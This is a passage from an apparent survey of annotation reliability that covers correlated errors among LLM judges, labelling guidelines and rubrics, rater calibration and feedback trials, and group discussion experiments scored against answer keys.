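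Changing the prompt isn't a reliable way to get independent raters. In Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, small choices of wording or model shifted the labels by 12 to 85 percentage points. This is a good reason to average over several prompts, but averaging removes only the noise that comes from the wording. On RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found that judges with different prompt styles shared their errors just as much as judges with the same style. Adding the five smaller models to a panel of six advanced ones raised the panel from the equivalent of 1.9 independent raters to 3.8, by their measure. But the mixed panel's vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three advanced models from different companies.

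*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) notes that a weighted majority vote with accurate weights is the best possible rule when errors are independent, and proves that it can fall short of the best rule when they aren't. A better rule has to account for the dependence between errors, which is difficult to estimate. Kohli used the correct answers to set weights that accounted for error correlations. These weights closed about a fifth of the gap to independent voting on RewardBench, but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI.

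Hossain and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of trusted answers and using it to find the judges' shared mistakes before choosing a voting rule. They tried this on eight datasets of factual claims, with 100 human-labelled examples for each, and the procedure led to a plain majority vote every time.

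## Experiments on guidelines and rubrics

Statistical models usually can't correct a misunderstanding that most raters share. Guidelines and rubrics tell raters what the question means before they answer it. A rubric is a set of criteria with a description of each score level.

### How a rule settles a disputed item

The two raters who disagreed about the chatbot's advice on a cold remedy might have agreed if the company had written better rules. There are four main ways to do this:

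- **Define the terms.** If "harmful" means "could injure someone who follows the advice", the first rater knows that the reply's courtesy is irrelevant.
- **Fix a threshold.** The rules could say whether a one-in-a-thousand risk of injury counts.
- **List edge cases.** One might be advice that is safe for most people but dangerous for the user who asked.
- **Divide the judgment.** Raters could first say whether the reply contains a medical error, then whether acting on it could injure this user.

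*In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) gives an example of an item that raters could not settle by thinking about it longer. The question is "Is there a toy dog in this image?" and the image shows a Chihuahua. A rater who thinks of children's toys says no, while one who knows that "toy" also names small breeds says yes. Neither has made a mistake about the picture. If the project adds the rule "select small breeds, not stuffed toys", both raters say yes. An online toy shop would add the opposite rule, and both would say no.

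In a method developed by Pradhan and colleagues, crowd workers search the web for images that the labeling instructions leave unclear. The people running the project decide how to label some of these images and add those decisions to the instructions. The search can find cases they had missed. For example, the researchers hadn't thought of small dog breeds until a worker sent them a Chihuahua. In tests on 40 images, raters were more accurate when given these ambiguous examples than when given randomly chosen ones. With random examples, the majority of nine raters was wrong on more than half of the ambiguous images in two of the six versions of the task. "Accurate" here means that the label matched what the people running the project intended, which is a fair standard when the only doubt is about what the question means.

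### Own view, short definition or detailed guidelines

Raters may understand each other perfectly and still disagree on questions such as whether a post is hateful. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that dataset creators should decide in advance between two kinds of labelling. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own views, so the dataset works like a survey. In prescriptive labelling, they apply the one view set out in the guidelines. A social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels.

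In a prescriptive project, disagreement means that a rater has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap. In a descriptive project, the raters may hold different opinions, which is one reason to keep several labels for a contested item. Röttger and colleagues complain that most datasets follow neither approach properly, so their labels record neither a range of views nor a single consistent one.

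To show the contrast, they recruited 60 crowd workers in the UK and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The team had chosen only hard cases, posts on which three earlier raters had split two to one.

| Question | Guidance | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel the post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
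| Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The third group got the new question about "criteria" and a definition, but agreed no more than the people who gave their own views. Without this group, the rise from 0.20 to 0.78 could have come from the new question, which might have made people set their feelings aside, or from having any definition as a common standard. The third group's definition said that hate speech is abusive and targets a protected group or its members. Two raters can accept that and still differ over what counts as abusive.

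The control is imperfect because the group with detailed guidelines also read a sentence that the third group didn't, asking them to judge objectively and disregard their feelings. One sentence is unlikely to account for a gap of 0.63 in kappa, but the experiment doesn't measure how much it contributed.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that detailed guidelines can get raters to apply "a specified belief rather than their subjective view". They don't claim the belief is correct, and the experiment had no answer key to test it against.

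An earlier experiment also found that a short definition did little for agreement. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, asked 56 people questions about 20 German tweets on the refugee crisis. About half of them saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 on every question and was not consistently higher for the group that saw the definition.

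The definition did change people's answers. Those who saw it wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% among those who didn't. The group that saw it also gave the same answer to "is this hate speech?" and "should Twitter ban it?" in all but 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues infer that people moved their own opinions towards the definition. They may instead have taken the second question to be about Twitter's policy, since the definition listed things that Twitter doesn't allow. Either way, a definition can change the labels without making raters agree more.

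Annotators seem to agree more when they apply legal definitions. *Towards Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (2023) reports an alpha of 0.623 for ten law students who applied them, though the students' training or an easier set of posts could explain the higher figure equally well.

### What kind of detail helps

The length of guidelines alone doesn't seem to matter. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had 354 people rate news articles for four kinds of bias on a scale from 1 to 6. Each kind had three definitions that named different concepts, and each definition had a short and a long version. The long versions added explanation and examples but no edge cases.

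The choice of concept changed the ratings for all four kinds of bias. The average rating for "linguistic bias" was 3.77 when the definition was about word choice, 3.40 when it was about grammar that hides who did what, and 2.97 when it was about demeaning labels. The length of the definition made a significant difference only for linguistic bias, and that difference was much smaller than the effect of the concept. Among people who had read the same definition, alpha was only 0.39 overall (0.40 for the long versions and 0.35 for the short ones). So two projects can both publish labels for "linguistic bias" that measure different things, and calculating agreement within each project wouldn't reveal the difference.

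These results fit with those of Röttger and colleagues if the useful part of a long guideline is its decisions about difficult cases. But written edge cases don't always help. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) had 864 people outline medical instruments in 14,040 surgical images, and compared the outlines with high-quality reference outlines. Some raters got minimal text instructions, and others got longer ones with counterexamples and unusual cases. The longer instructions made no significant difference to accuracy, although professional annotators had said in a survey that they expected such text to help.

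Adding pictures to the longer text did cut the odds of a severe error, meaning an outline that scored zero against the reference, to 0.37 times the odds with the minimal text. Most of the improvement came on difficult images, such as those with poor lighting. The type of annotator mattered even more, with the odds of a severe error for professionals 0.09 times those for crowd workers.

Pradhan and colleagues found the opposite about pictures. Their raters did best with short verbal tags such as "robot dog", and worse when a picture accompanied the tag. The tasks probably explain the difference. Anyone can recognise a robot dog and only needs to know whether it counts, whereas an untrained person may know that instruments count but fail to recognise one in a dark image.

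### Whether raters follow the rules they agree on

Raters can reach the same label for different reasons, so high agreement under guidelines doesn't prove that they are applying them. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 200 sentences from news articles, using 12 guidelines for telling subjective sentences from objective ones. One pair of raters chose a label in the usual way. The other pair never saw the labels and recorded only which guidelines applied to each sentence, and the researchers then converted those records into labels.

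In two batches of 100 sentences, the first pair of annotators used the usual method and had alphas of 0.54 and 0.62. The second pair recorded which guidelines applied, and the researchers converted their answers into two labels. Alphas for the converted labels were only slightly lower, at 0.46 and 0.58. The second pair agreed less on which guidelines applied, with alphas of 0.29 and 0.39, but most of these disagreements disappeared in the conversion. The first pair reported that they relied less on the guidelines and more on their own criteria as the study went on. That may be harmless if they had absorbed the rules by then, but we can't tell from their labels whether they had. Recording guidelines took about 150 minutes per batch, compared with 60 for the usual method.

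Dividing a judgment into parts can also change the result. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that people label things differently when asked about the facts a rule depends on than when asked whether something breaks the rule. A project might ask raters only for facts, such as whether a photo shows fried food, because raters agree on those more easily, and then apply the rule by formula. The resulting verdicts may differ from those the same raters would have given if asked directly. According to MIT's account of the study, models trained on factual labels often judge rule violations more harshly than people do.

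### Scoring rubrics

Teachers used rubrics long before AI companies did, mainly to grade essays and other work without a single right answer. Jonsson and Svingby reviewed the research in 2007 and concluded that rubrics can make scoring more consistent, especially when raters also get example answers or training. They also concluded that a rubric doesn't by itself ensure validity, which is whether the scores measure the quality they are supposed to measure.

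*A review of rubric use in higher education*, a later survey, likewise found that rubrics can lead raters to "a relatively common interpretation" of students' work. It called for more rigorous methods and more attention to validity and reliability. *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics* (Panadero and Jonsson, 2020) reported that the evidence in favour of rubrics had grown, but so had the criticism.

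A rubric could improve consistency without improving validity. If an essay rubric gives points for a thesis statement in the first paragraph and for at least five citations, teachers will agree on the scores almost perfectly, as the raters did on *MKA*'s checkable criteria, but a formulaic essay will outscore an original one. Testing validity requires comparing the scores with a judgment of quality that doesn't depend on the rubric, and that judgment is usually slow, expensive and open to dispute.

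With an analytic rubric, raters score each criterion separately, while with a holistic one they give a single overall score. A guide by Ontario's higher education quality council, HEQCO (2020), which draws partly on Jonsson and Svingby, says analytic rubrics are often more accurate for judging individuals, while holistic ones are thought to be easier and cheaper for large assessments. By that reasoning, an analytic rubric is more useful to a project that will train a model on each label than to one that only needs an average score for a chatbot. But the scores on an analytic rubric still have to be combined, and the rubric's author chooses the weights.

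### Examples that people copy

Guidelines usually include examples, and people may copy features of those examples that the guidelines' author never meant as rules. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) call this instruction bias in *Don't Blame the Annotator*. They studied 14 language benchmarks with questions written by crowd workers. In the average benchmark, about 73% of the examples in the instructions shared one pattern of wording, as did about 61% of the questions workers wrote. In one benchmark, about 36% of the examples asked for a name in nearly the same words, as did about 59% of the workers' questions.

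To check whether the pattern was natural for the task, the team ran a small test in which graduate students wrote questions with and without seeing examples. When asked to write questions about how long an event takes, students used the phrase "how long" in 68% of questions if the instructions had examples and 38% if they didn't. On the naming task, the figures were 32% and 8%.

Copying can make a model look better than it is. Parmar and colleagues trained models only on questions that fitted the pattern. The smaller models averaged 55.9 on new questions that fitted the pattern, but 42.2 on questions that didn't.

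This research examined questions people wrote, not labels they assigned, so it doesn't show that examples bias judgments. It does apply directly to the written reasons that some projects collect with deliberated labels. If every sample explanation in the guidelines begins by checking whether a medical reply has a disclaimer, many raters' explanations will probably begin there too. A reader might then mistake this similarity for independent support.

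### Revising a codebook where language models disagree

Researchers often call their guidelines a codebook, especially when the guidelines define a long list of labels. Writing a good one can take months, because experts must come across difficult cases before they can write rules for them. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could find those cases sooner.

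Two education experts spent six months developing a codebook for tutoring sessions. It had 29 labels for things a tutor might do, such as giving a hint or praising effort. Each entry had an explanation, clear examples, borderline cases that did and didn't qualify, and cases outside the category. Researchers later had six models from different companies use the first version to label 6,595 remarks by tutors. They scored disagreement on each remark from 0, when all six models chose the same label, to 1, when all six chose different ones. The score is the entropy of the votes divided by its maximum, so a three-to-three split scores 1 / log₂ 6, or about 0.39.

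The same two experts then gave advice on the disputed cases in three ways, and a model used it to revise the codebook:

- **Checking revisions.** A model proposed new wording, and the experts accepted, rejected or edited it.
- **Answering questions.** A model wrote questions about where each label's boundaries lay, and the experts answered them without seeing the disputed remarks.
- **Labelling with reasons.** The experts labelled 120 disputed remarks, without seeing the models' answers, and explained each choice.

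To test each codebook, the six models used it to label 4,032 other remarks on which the experts had reached a consensus. The table shows how often the models' combined label matched that consensus, averaged over eight ways of combining the votes, including majority voting and Dawid–Skene.

| Codebook | Match with expert consensus | Time per expert |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 53.4% | – |
| Revised by a model alone | 53.1% | None |
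| Experts checked revisions | 52.0–53.7% | 0.9 hours |
| Experts answered questions | 55.2–60.5% | 3.0 hours |
| Experts labelled with reasons | 64.9% | 2.8 hours |
| Experts' own final version | 57.8% | About 300 hours, for the whole project |

Having the experts check the model's revisions brought little or no gain. He et al. suggest that the model had to guess which side of each boundary the experts would choose, because nobody had told it. The experts could correct a wrong guess only if they noticed it in plausible text, whereas they had to decide each case when they labelled remarks themselves.

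The comparison of three hours with 300 is less impressive than it looks, because the experts gave the advice after finishing their six months of work and could draw on what they had learned. They also went through the three methods in the same order, and the methods changed different numbers of entries. With only two experts and one project, the ranking of the methods may not hold elsewhere.

The result also measures agreement with two experts rather than accuracy. The same two experts explained their choices and set the consensus labels used as the standard, so the best codebook was the one that taught the models to imitate them most closely. They never revised a remark's label once they had agreed on it, even if they later changed the rules, so some of the final codebook's apparent errors could be cases where the experts had changed their minds.

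The experts found answering questions the most demanding method, rating it 7 out of 7 for mental effort, compared with 3.5 for labelling with reasons. They also rated it highest for bringing up distinctions they hadn't considered. Another method matched the experts better, but a project that wants its experts to reflect on what the labels should mean might still choose the questions.

### Clarifying the question or replacing the rater's judgment

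A rule can raise agreement in two ways. It may clear up a misunderstanding, as with the toy dog, where either rater would gladly have switched answers once they knew what the project meant. Or the raters may have understood the question and disagreed, then given the answer the rule required. Kappa rises in both cases, but in the second the dataset records the reflection of whoever wrote the rule instead of the raters' own.

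That can still be an improvement. Someone who writes a good guideline may have spent months on cases that a rater sees for two minutes, and other people can examine and criticize a written rule more easily than twenty raters' private standards. But if the rule is wrong, every rater who follows it makes the same mistake, as in the earlier example of guidelines that treat any disclaimer as safe. Even a careful author is only one person or committee, and others who thought just as carefully might have reached a different conclusion.

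An experiment could test whether detailed guidelines raise agreement by removing misreadings of the question or by replacing raters' judgment. Raters would first label a set of items alone. Half would then get detailed guidelines, and the other half would get a plain statement of what the question means, extra time, and the best arguments on each side. Some weeks later, both groups would say which labels they now think are right, and the first group would be free to reject the guidelines. If the guidelines had only removed misreadings, the first group would stand by the labels it gave under them, and the second group would have reached mostly the same ones. If the guidelines had replaced the raters' judgment, many in the first group would return to their earlier answers, or the second group would settle on different labels.

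People may also come to believe a rule because they have spent hours applying it, as may have happened to those who read Twitter's definition. To test this, a third group could get equally detailed guidelines that decide the edge cases the other way. If the raters within each group with guidelines agreed strongly, but the two groups later stood by opposite labels, their endorsement would show only that guidelines are persuasive. Röttger and colleagues tested one set of detailed guidelines and didn't ask the raters afterwards what they thought of it, so their kappa of 0.78 is compatible with either explanation.

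## Trials of rater training and feedback

Two raters can read the same guidelines and still apply them differently. Calibration training is meant to prevent this. Raters practise on items whose scores the trainers have already agreed, and the trainers explain any mistakes. In controlled trials, this has often brought raters' scores closer to the trainers' scores. Researchers usually call that an increase in accuracy, but they seldom test whether the trainers' scores were right.

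### A calibration programme, step by step

Raczynski (2014), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy*, describes how the Georgia Center for Assessment trained people to score a writing test for tenth-grade students. Four experts who had helped develop the test independently scored about 175 essays, giving 1 to 5 points each for ideas, organisation, style and conventions (grammar and usage). The programme used only essays on which at least three experts agreed, and treated their score as correct.

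For each of the four qualities, raters read the rubric and studied 18 benchmark essays, each with its agreed score and a short explanation. They then scored ten practice essays, read the explanation after each one, and noted any they wanted to discuss with a trainer.

A company could train people to label its chatbot's medical replies in the same way. The reply about the cold remedy might be a benchmark, with the agreed label "harmful" and a note about the decongestant. Raters would practise on similar replies and then take a qualifying test, and only those who matched enough of the agreed labels would start work. The company would then hide gold items among their ordinary work to check for mistakes and for "rater drift", a gradual change in a rater's standard. If a rater began to match fewer of the agreed labels, a trainer would go through the recent mistakes with them and might ask them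 to repeat the training.

A project that measures rater drift needs both the average error and the average size of the errors, ignoring their direction. Raczynski points out that a rater who scores half the essays a point too high and the other half a point too low has an average error of zero, and so looks perfect by that measure. The average size of the errors reveals the problem, but it doesn't show whether a rater is harsh or lenient.

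It also needs many check items. During an earlier Georgia writing test, the raters in Raczynski's study each scored at least 480 check essays and gave the same score as the experts on about 65% of them. With 480 items, chance typically shifts a rater's agreement rate by about two percentage points. With 20, the shift would be about 11 points, and a real decline from 75% to 65% would be hard to notice. But if each label takes an hour, 480 check items would take each rater 12 working weeks.

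### Frame-of-reference training and error training

Early training programmes warned raters about suspicious patterns in their scores. In a halo error, one strong quality leads the rater to give high scores for everything. Lenient raters score everyone too high, and raters with a "central tendency" avoid both ends of the scale.

This kind of training, known as error training, made the patterns less common but didn't make raters more accurate. *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (Borman, 1979) reported an experiment on ratings of videotaped performances, in which training reduced halo without improving accuracy. Raczynski describes a worse result from 1980, when Bernardin and Pence had 72 students rate college instructors. Students trained to avoid halo and leniency showed less of both, but their ratings were further from the reference scores than those of untrained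 students.

A likely reason is that some essays are good in every respect, and a rater who has learned to distrust uniform scores will mark them down for something. Murphy and Balzer (1989), in *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, combined ten studies with 1,096 participants and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between measures of rater errors such as halo and measures of accuracy. The amount of halo in a rater's scores is therefore almost useless for judging whether the scores are right.

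Frame-of-reference training teaches raters one shared standard. *Beyond rating accuracy* (Gorman, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that takes about 45 minutes. The trainer reads out the definition of each quality and gives examples of behaviour at different score levels. The raters watch a practice video, score it, and discuss everyone's scores, which are shown on a whiteboard. The trainer then explains why the person in the video should receive a particular "target score" for each quality.

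Gorman and colleagues pooled four experiments in which 471 students watched one weak and one strong performance by executives playing a sales manager. Training affected students' ratings of the weak performance more than their ratings of the strong one, and which university ran the session made little difference.

Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to error training, frame-of-reference "accuracy training", both, or neither. Accuracy training made ratings more accurate. Error training reduced halo but had no effect on accuracy. People who received both were less accurate than those who received only accuracy training, so error training seems to have undone some of the benefit.

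### The meta-analyses and their measures of accuracy

In *Rater training for performance appraisal*, Woehr and Huffcutt (1994) combined 29 studies, mostly of ratings of people's work. According to Raczynski, they found that frame-of-reference training had a large positive effect on accuracy. By convention, "large" means a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations between the trained and untrained groups.

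They also examined behavioural observation training, which teaches raters to notice and remember what people do, for instance by taking notes. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (2019) reports that they found gains of 0.77 standard deviations in rating accuracy and 0.49 in observational accuracy.

These outcomes differ in how much they depend on experts. Rating accuracy is how close ratings are to a set of reference scores. Observational accuracy is how correctly raters report what happened, and researchers may test it by giving raters a list of behaviours and asking which ones they saw. Researchers can check a recording to see whether a manager asked for an employee's opinion, but whether the manager deserves a 3 for leadership is a matter of judgment.

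Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, updated the analysis with more than four times as many studies. They confirmed that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy, but the size of the gain depended on how accuracy was defined. The gains were largest for behavioural accuracy, which concerns what raters observed, and Borman's differential accuracy, which is based on the correlation between a rater's scores and the reference scores.

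Correlation can miss a consistent error. A rater who scores every chatbot reply one point too high correlates perfectly with the reference scores but never matches them. This doesn't matter if a company only wants to rank its replies, but it does if the company plans to delete every reply that scores above 3 for harm.

The comparison groups in these studies may also have made training look better than it is. McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, argue that earlier experiments lacked rigorous control groups, which made it easy to show an improvement. They tested the parts of frame-of-reference training separately against a more carefully designed control. Repeated practice made raters more accurate, and feedback on the practice ratings increased the gain. Lessons about the standard made raters agree more but no more accurate than the control group, so a project that measured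 only agreement would have wrongly concluded that the lessons improved accuracy.

### Group discussion or self-paced study

Raczynski expected raters to learn more in a group, where they could hear each other's explanations. To test this, he randomly assigned 66 experienced essay raters to six groups of 11, each with its own trainer. Three groups discussed the benchmark and practice essays together. In the other three, raters studied the same material at their own pace and each met individually with the trainer twice. Four raters dropped out, and the remaining 62 all scored the same 50 essays.

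A score counted as accurate only if it matched the experts' score exactly. The table converts Raczynski's estimates into match rates.

| Quality | Self-paced | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 71% | 71% |
| Organisation | 76% | 76% |
| Style | 73% | 74% |
| Conventions | 71% | 75% |

Only the gap for conventions was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant in a better-fitting model that accounted for how much the experts had disagreed about each essay. Raczynski concluded that self-paced training was as effective as the more expensive group sessions.

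The data support a weaker conclusion. For ideas, the margin of error allows a difference of about four percentage points in either direction, and that calculation ignores any differences between the six trainers. Raczynski's power analysis shows that, after accounting for the grouping, a trial of this size had only about a 60% chance of detecting even a large effect. The trial also had no untrained group, so it can't show how much either method improved on the raters' existing skills.

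Match rates depended more on whether the experts had agreed with each other than on the training method. Among self-paced raters, the match rate for ideas was 79% on essays where all four experts had agreed and 63% on essays where one had dissented. The test excluded essays on which the experts split two against two, so the match rates in the table would probably have been lower on a full range of essays.

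### Feedback for grant reviewers

Many labelling projects send raters a summary of how their scores compare with everyone else's, which is much cheaper than training. Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of feedback in *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*. The study took place at the Foundation Dam, the Norwegian funder whose reviews were the least reliable in the later comparison of four funders.

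They randomly assigned 42 reviewers to one of two kinds of feedback. One group received two individual reports, which compared each reviewer's average score and spread of scores with those of the whole committee. The second report arrived ten days before the deadline, while reviewers could still change their scores. The other group received one general report with the number of proposals and the committee's overall distribution of scores.

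The individual reports made no detectable difference to agreement on quality. On a ten-point scale, the average gap between two reviewers of the same proposal fell from 2.2 to 1.9 points in the individual group and from 2.0 to 1.8 in the general group. After the feedback, about half the pairs in each group gave scores within one point of each other (49.6% and 49.7%). The trial had no group without feedback, so the small improvement in both groups may have come from the reports, from another year's experience, or from a different set of proposals.

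Reviewers also had to decide whether each proposal was eligible for funding. Only the individual reports covered eligibility, yet agreement on these decisions rose from 86% to 93% in the general group and hardly changed in the individual group. Hesselberg and colleagues could not explain the difference and suspect that it is an artefact.

The reports could help a reviewer who was harsher than the rest of the committee, but they probably didn't address the main source of disagreement. In the later study of Norwegian funders, most disagreement was about particular proposals, which the reports didn't mention. Even so, 17 of the 18 reviewers who answered the survey wanted individual feedback again.

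Even if agreement had risen, the trial could not have shown that the scores were better. The feedback used the committee's average as its standard, so a reviewer who correctly spotted weaknesses that everyone else missed would have looked too harsh.

### An eleven-minute video

Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, got a much larger effect from a short training video. They randomly assigned 75 professors of public health to watch the video or not. It explained the nine-point scale of the US National Institutes of Health, on which 1 is the best score and 5 still means "good". The researchers worried that academics would treat the middle of the scale as a failing grade, as they would when marking a student's work.

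The professors then read four short descriptions, such as a proposal that is strong but has numerous minor weaknesses, and scored each one. Those who had watched the video chose the correct score 74% of the time, compared with 35% for the others. Reliability was 0.89 with the video (confidence interval 0.71 to 0.99) and 0.61 without it (0.32 to 0.96). These reliability estimates are imprecise because there were only four descriptions, and their confidence intervals overlap widely.

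Experienced reviewers said they knew the scale better than novices did, but they were no more accurate. This is evidence that people can use a scale for years without knowing what its numbers mean, and it suggests that spending eleven minutes explaining the scale to raters is worthwhile.

The trial had an answer key because the descriptions came word for word from the scale's official definitions, but participants didn't review any proposals. A reviewer may know that one moderate weakness makes a proposal a 5 and still disagree with a colleague about whether a small sample is a moderate weakness. Sattler and colleagues say their result is probably a best case. Their result and the Norwegian trial together suggest that brief training can teach people what the scores mean, but that disagreements about the substance of a proposal are harder to remove.

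### How long the effects last

Most trials test raters within hours or weeks of training. One of the longest gaps is six months, in a 1975 experiment by Latham, Wexley and Pursell that Raczynski describes. Participants rated videotaped job candidates. Some saw a candidate start well and fade, while others saw the same candidate start less well and improve. The trained participants gave similar average ratings to both versions, which suggests they were still resisting first impressions. Raczynski notes that similar averages don't show that the ratings were accurate.

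In a trial by the *British Medical Journal*, reviewers who used a self-taught package identified more errors in manuscripts, but those who attended a workshop did not improve significantly. The gain from the package did not appear to last, according to *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* (2022), which suggests repeated sessions or a longer course. In *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* (2019), trained physicians reached only fair agreement when they reviewed medical reports. The study therefore recommends periodic retraining, but it did not test whether retraining works.

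The Georgia figures can't show how much raters drift either. The raters matched the experts on about 65% of check essays during the earlier project and on 71% to 76% of essays immediately after the new training. Drift might explain part of the gap, but the two sets of essays came from different tests, and the later set excluded essays on which the experts had disagreed. Measuring drift would require comparable check items at the beginning, middle and end of a project.

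If every rater gradually becomes more lenient, check items will reveal the drift, but measures of agreement won't.

For deliberated labels, however, a rater's match rate can fall because the rater has learned something. Someone who has researched three hundred medical replies may know about a drug interaction that the trainers overlooked, and on the check items would look like a rater who had drifted. Before retraining anyone, the company should ask raters why they changed their labels, because the agreed label may be wrong.

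### When accuracy means matching the trainers

In most of this research, "accuracy" means agreement with people whom the researchers chose as experts. In Raczynski's study, the same four experts set the scores for both the training essays and the test essays. Gorman and colleagues got the reference scores for their videos from three graduate students, who had an average of three years' experience as assessors. The students rated each video separately and then met to reach a consensus, so the reference scores are themselves deliberated labels. Gorman and colleagues acknowledge that researchers define "true scores" in different ways and that experts often disagree.

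Such a trial can show that raters learned a standard, but not that the standard was right. This could matter a great deal when a project combines several raters' labels. Suppose untrained raters are each right on about 80% of yes-or-no items and make their mistakes independently. After training, each rater matches the trainers' label on 95% of items, whether or not the trainers are right, and the remaining 5% are independent slips. The table shows the results if the trainers are right on 90% or 99% of items.

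| | Untrained | Trained, trainers 90% right | Trained, trainers 99% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with trainers, each rater | – | 95% | 95% |
| Agreement between two raters | 68% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Accuracy of each rater | 80% | 86% | 94% |
| Accuracy of a majority of five | 94% | 90% | 99% |

With the less accurate trainers, training improves every individual rater but makes the panel worse. On the 10% of items that the trainers get wrong, each rater's accuracy falls from 80% to 5%, so a vote can no longer correct the mistake. With the more accurate trainers, the panel improves. Raters match the trainers and agree with each other equally often in both cases, so a project can't tell from a trial that reports only those figures whether training makes its panel better or worse.

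Defenders of expert standards can reply that some of these standards have been checked against later events. Shepherd, Frampton and colleagues (2018), in *Peer review of health research funding proposals*, note that some studies of grant review have found good correlations between reviewers' scores and the estimated scientific impact of funded projects. If that held for a particular group of experts, it would be reasonable to train others to score as they do.

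The wider evidence is weaker. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a review that called peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance". Studies of funded projects also can't show what the rejected projects would have achieved. None of the three trials of essay raters and grant reviewers compared its reference scores with later outcomes.

A project can avoid the circularity by taking its test items from a different source than its training items. For medical replies, the company's trainers could write the benchmarks, and a pharmacist who had never seen the guidelines could set the correct labels for the test. If training brought raters' labels closer to the trainers' but no closer to the pharmacist's, the company would know it had taught its own standard without making the labels more accurate.

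## Experiments on discussion where the right answer is known

In calibration training, a trainer tells raters which score is right, but raters in a discussion usually have only each other's arguments. They may settle on the correct label or on the label of whoever argues best. If the two raters who disagreed about the cold remedy talked it over, the second might show the first that the remedy contains a decongestant, and both would then mark the reply "harmful". Or the first might point out that millions of people take the remedy without trouble, and both would mark the reply "fine". They would agree fully in either case, so researchers need an answer key to tell whether the raters chose the correct label.

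### When discussion raises accuracy

With a key, researchers can count how many wrong labels a discussion corrects and how many right labels it spoils. If a share p of the first-pass labels are right, and discussion corrects a share c of the wrong ones and spoils a share s of the right ones, accuracy changes by

(1 − p)c − ps.

For example, arguments might correct 30% of wrong labels and change 10% of right ones to wrong. If half the labels were right to begin with, accuracy rises by 10 percentage points. If 80% were right, it falls by 2 points, because there were more right labels to change. Gains measured on very hard items may therefore not carry over to ordinary ones.

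A project can avoid most of this danger by discussing only disputed items. When two raters disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so p is 50%. Discussion then helps whenever the rater who is right persuades the other more often than the other way around. It can't correct a mistake that both raters made, because they don't discuss items they agree on.

### Crowd workers in groups of three

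In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018), crowd workers discussed two kinds of text. In one task, they judged whether 40 Amazon reviews were sarcastic. Five earlier raters had split three to two on each review. In the other, they judged whether each of 40 sentences expressed that a person had lived or died in a particular place. This second task had official labelling rules, and 25 of its sentences had known answers. A "correct" answer here is one that follows those rules.

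The procedure had four stages, which started an hour apart:

1. Workers labelled ten texts alone, gave their confidence, highlighted evidence and predicted whether other people would disagree.
2. The system formed groups of three in which exactly one person dissented. Each member explained their label in a text chat, under a pseudonym.
3. The groups discussed the same texts again. Each worker then privately chose a final label or marked the text "irresolvable".
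4. Workers saw everyone's final answers and said why the group had or hadn't agreed.

The "irresolvable" option let workers record that a text had no clear answer instead of picking a side. It also made the final labels more informative, because workers who changed sides could easily have chosen "irresolvable" instead.

The full procedure had 316 workers. Two smaller arms tested simpler explanations for any improvement. In one, 26 workers saw who had agreed and disagreed with them and could change their labels, but couldn't talk. In the other, 24 workers reconsidered their labels without seeing anyone else's.

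Schaekermann and colleagues scored each worker on the 25 sentences with known answers by F1, which combines the share of the worker's "yes" answers that were right with the share of true "yes" cases the worker found. Scores were significantly higher after discussion than in the first stage or in the two arms without discussion, where workers only looked again or only learned that others disagreed. Workers in those two arms did no better than workers in the first stage.

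Groups that began split two against one ended with the original majority's label about half the time. The researchers take this as evidence against groupthink. But the other half includes groups that never agreed as well as those the dissenter persuaded, so the result doesn't show that one person was as persuasive as two.

Somewhat surprisingly, groups in which everyone wrote about the same amount resolved fewer disputes, and their resolutions were less often right. Perhaps in the less even groups, the worker who had spotted the relevant rule did most of the explaining and the others only needed to agree. The evidence is thin, because the pattern only just reached significance in a statistical procedure that tried many variables.

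The experiment has other weaknesses. The smaller arms had only 24 and 26 workers, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from a second look. The F1 scores left out "irresolvable" labels, so workers could improve their scores by marking hard sentences "irresolvable". The team had also offered workers 50 cents for each disputed text on which the whole group voted for the correct answer, which gave them a reason to agree. Because few texts had a known answer, the team eventually paid this bonus to every group that agreed on a label.

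*Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (Khadar, Runningen and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the same data, suggests a smaller benefit. Plain accuracy on 21 of the keyed sentences, including some labels that nobody had disputed, rose only from 47.2% to 48.9%. Across the whole task, 7.6% of labels switched to the opposite answer and 3.2% became "irresolvable".

### Stored arguments and live conversations

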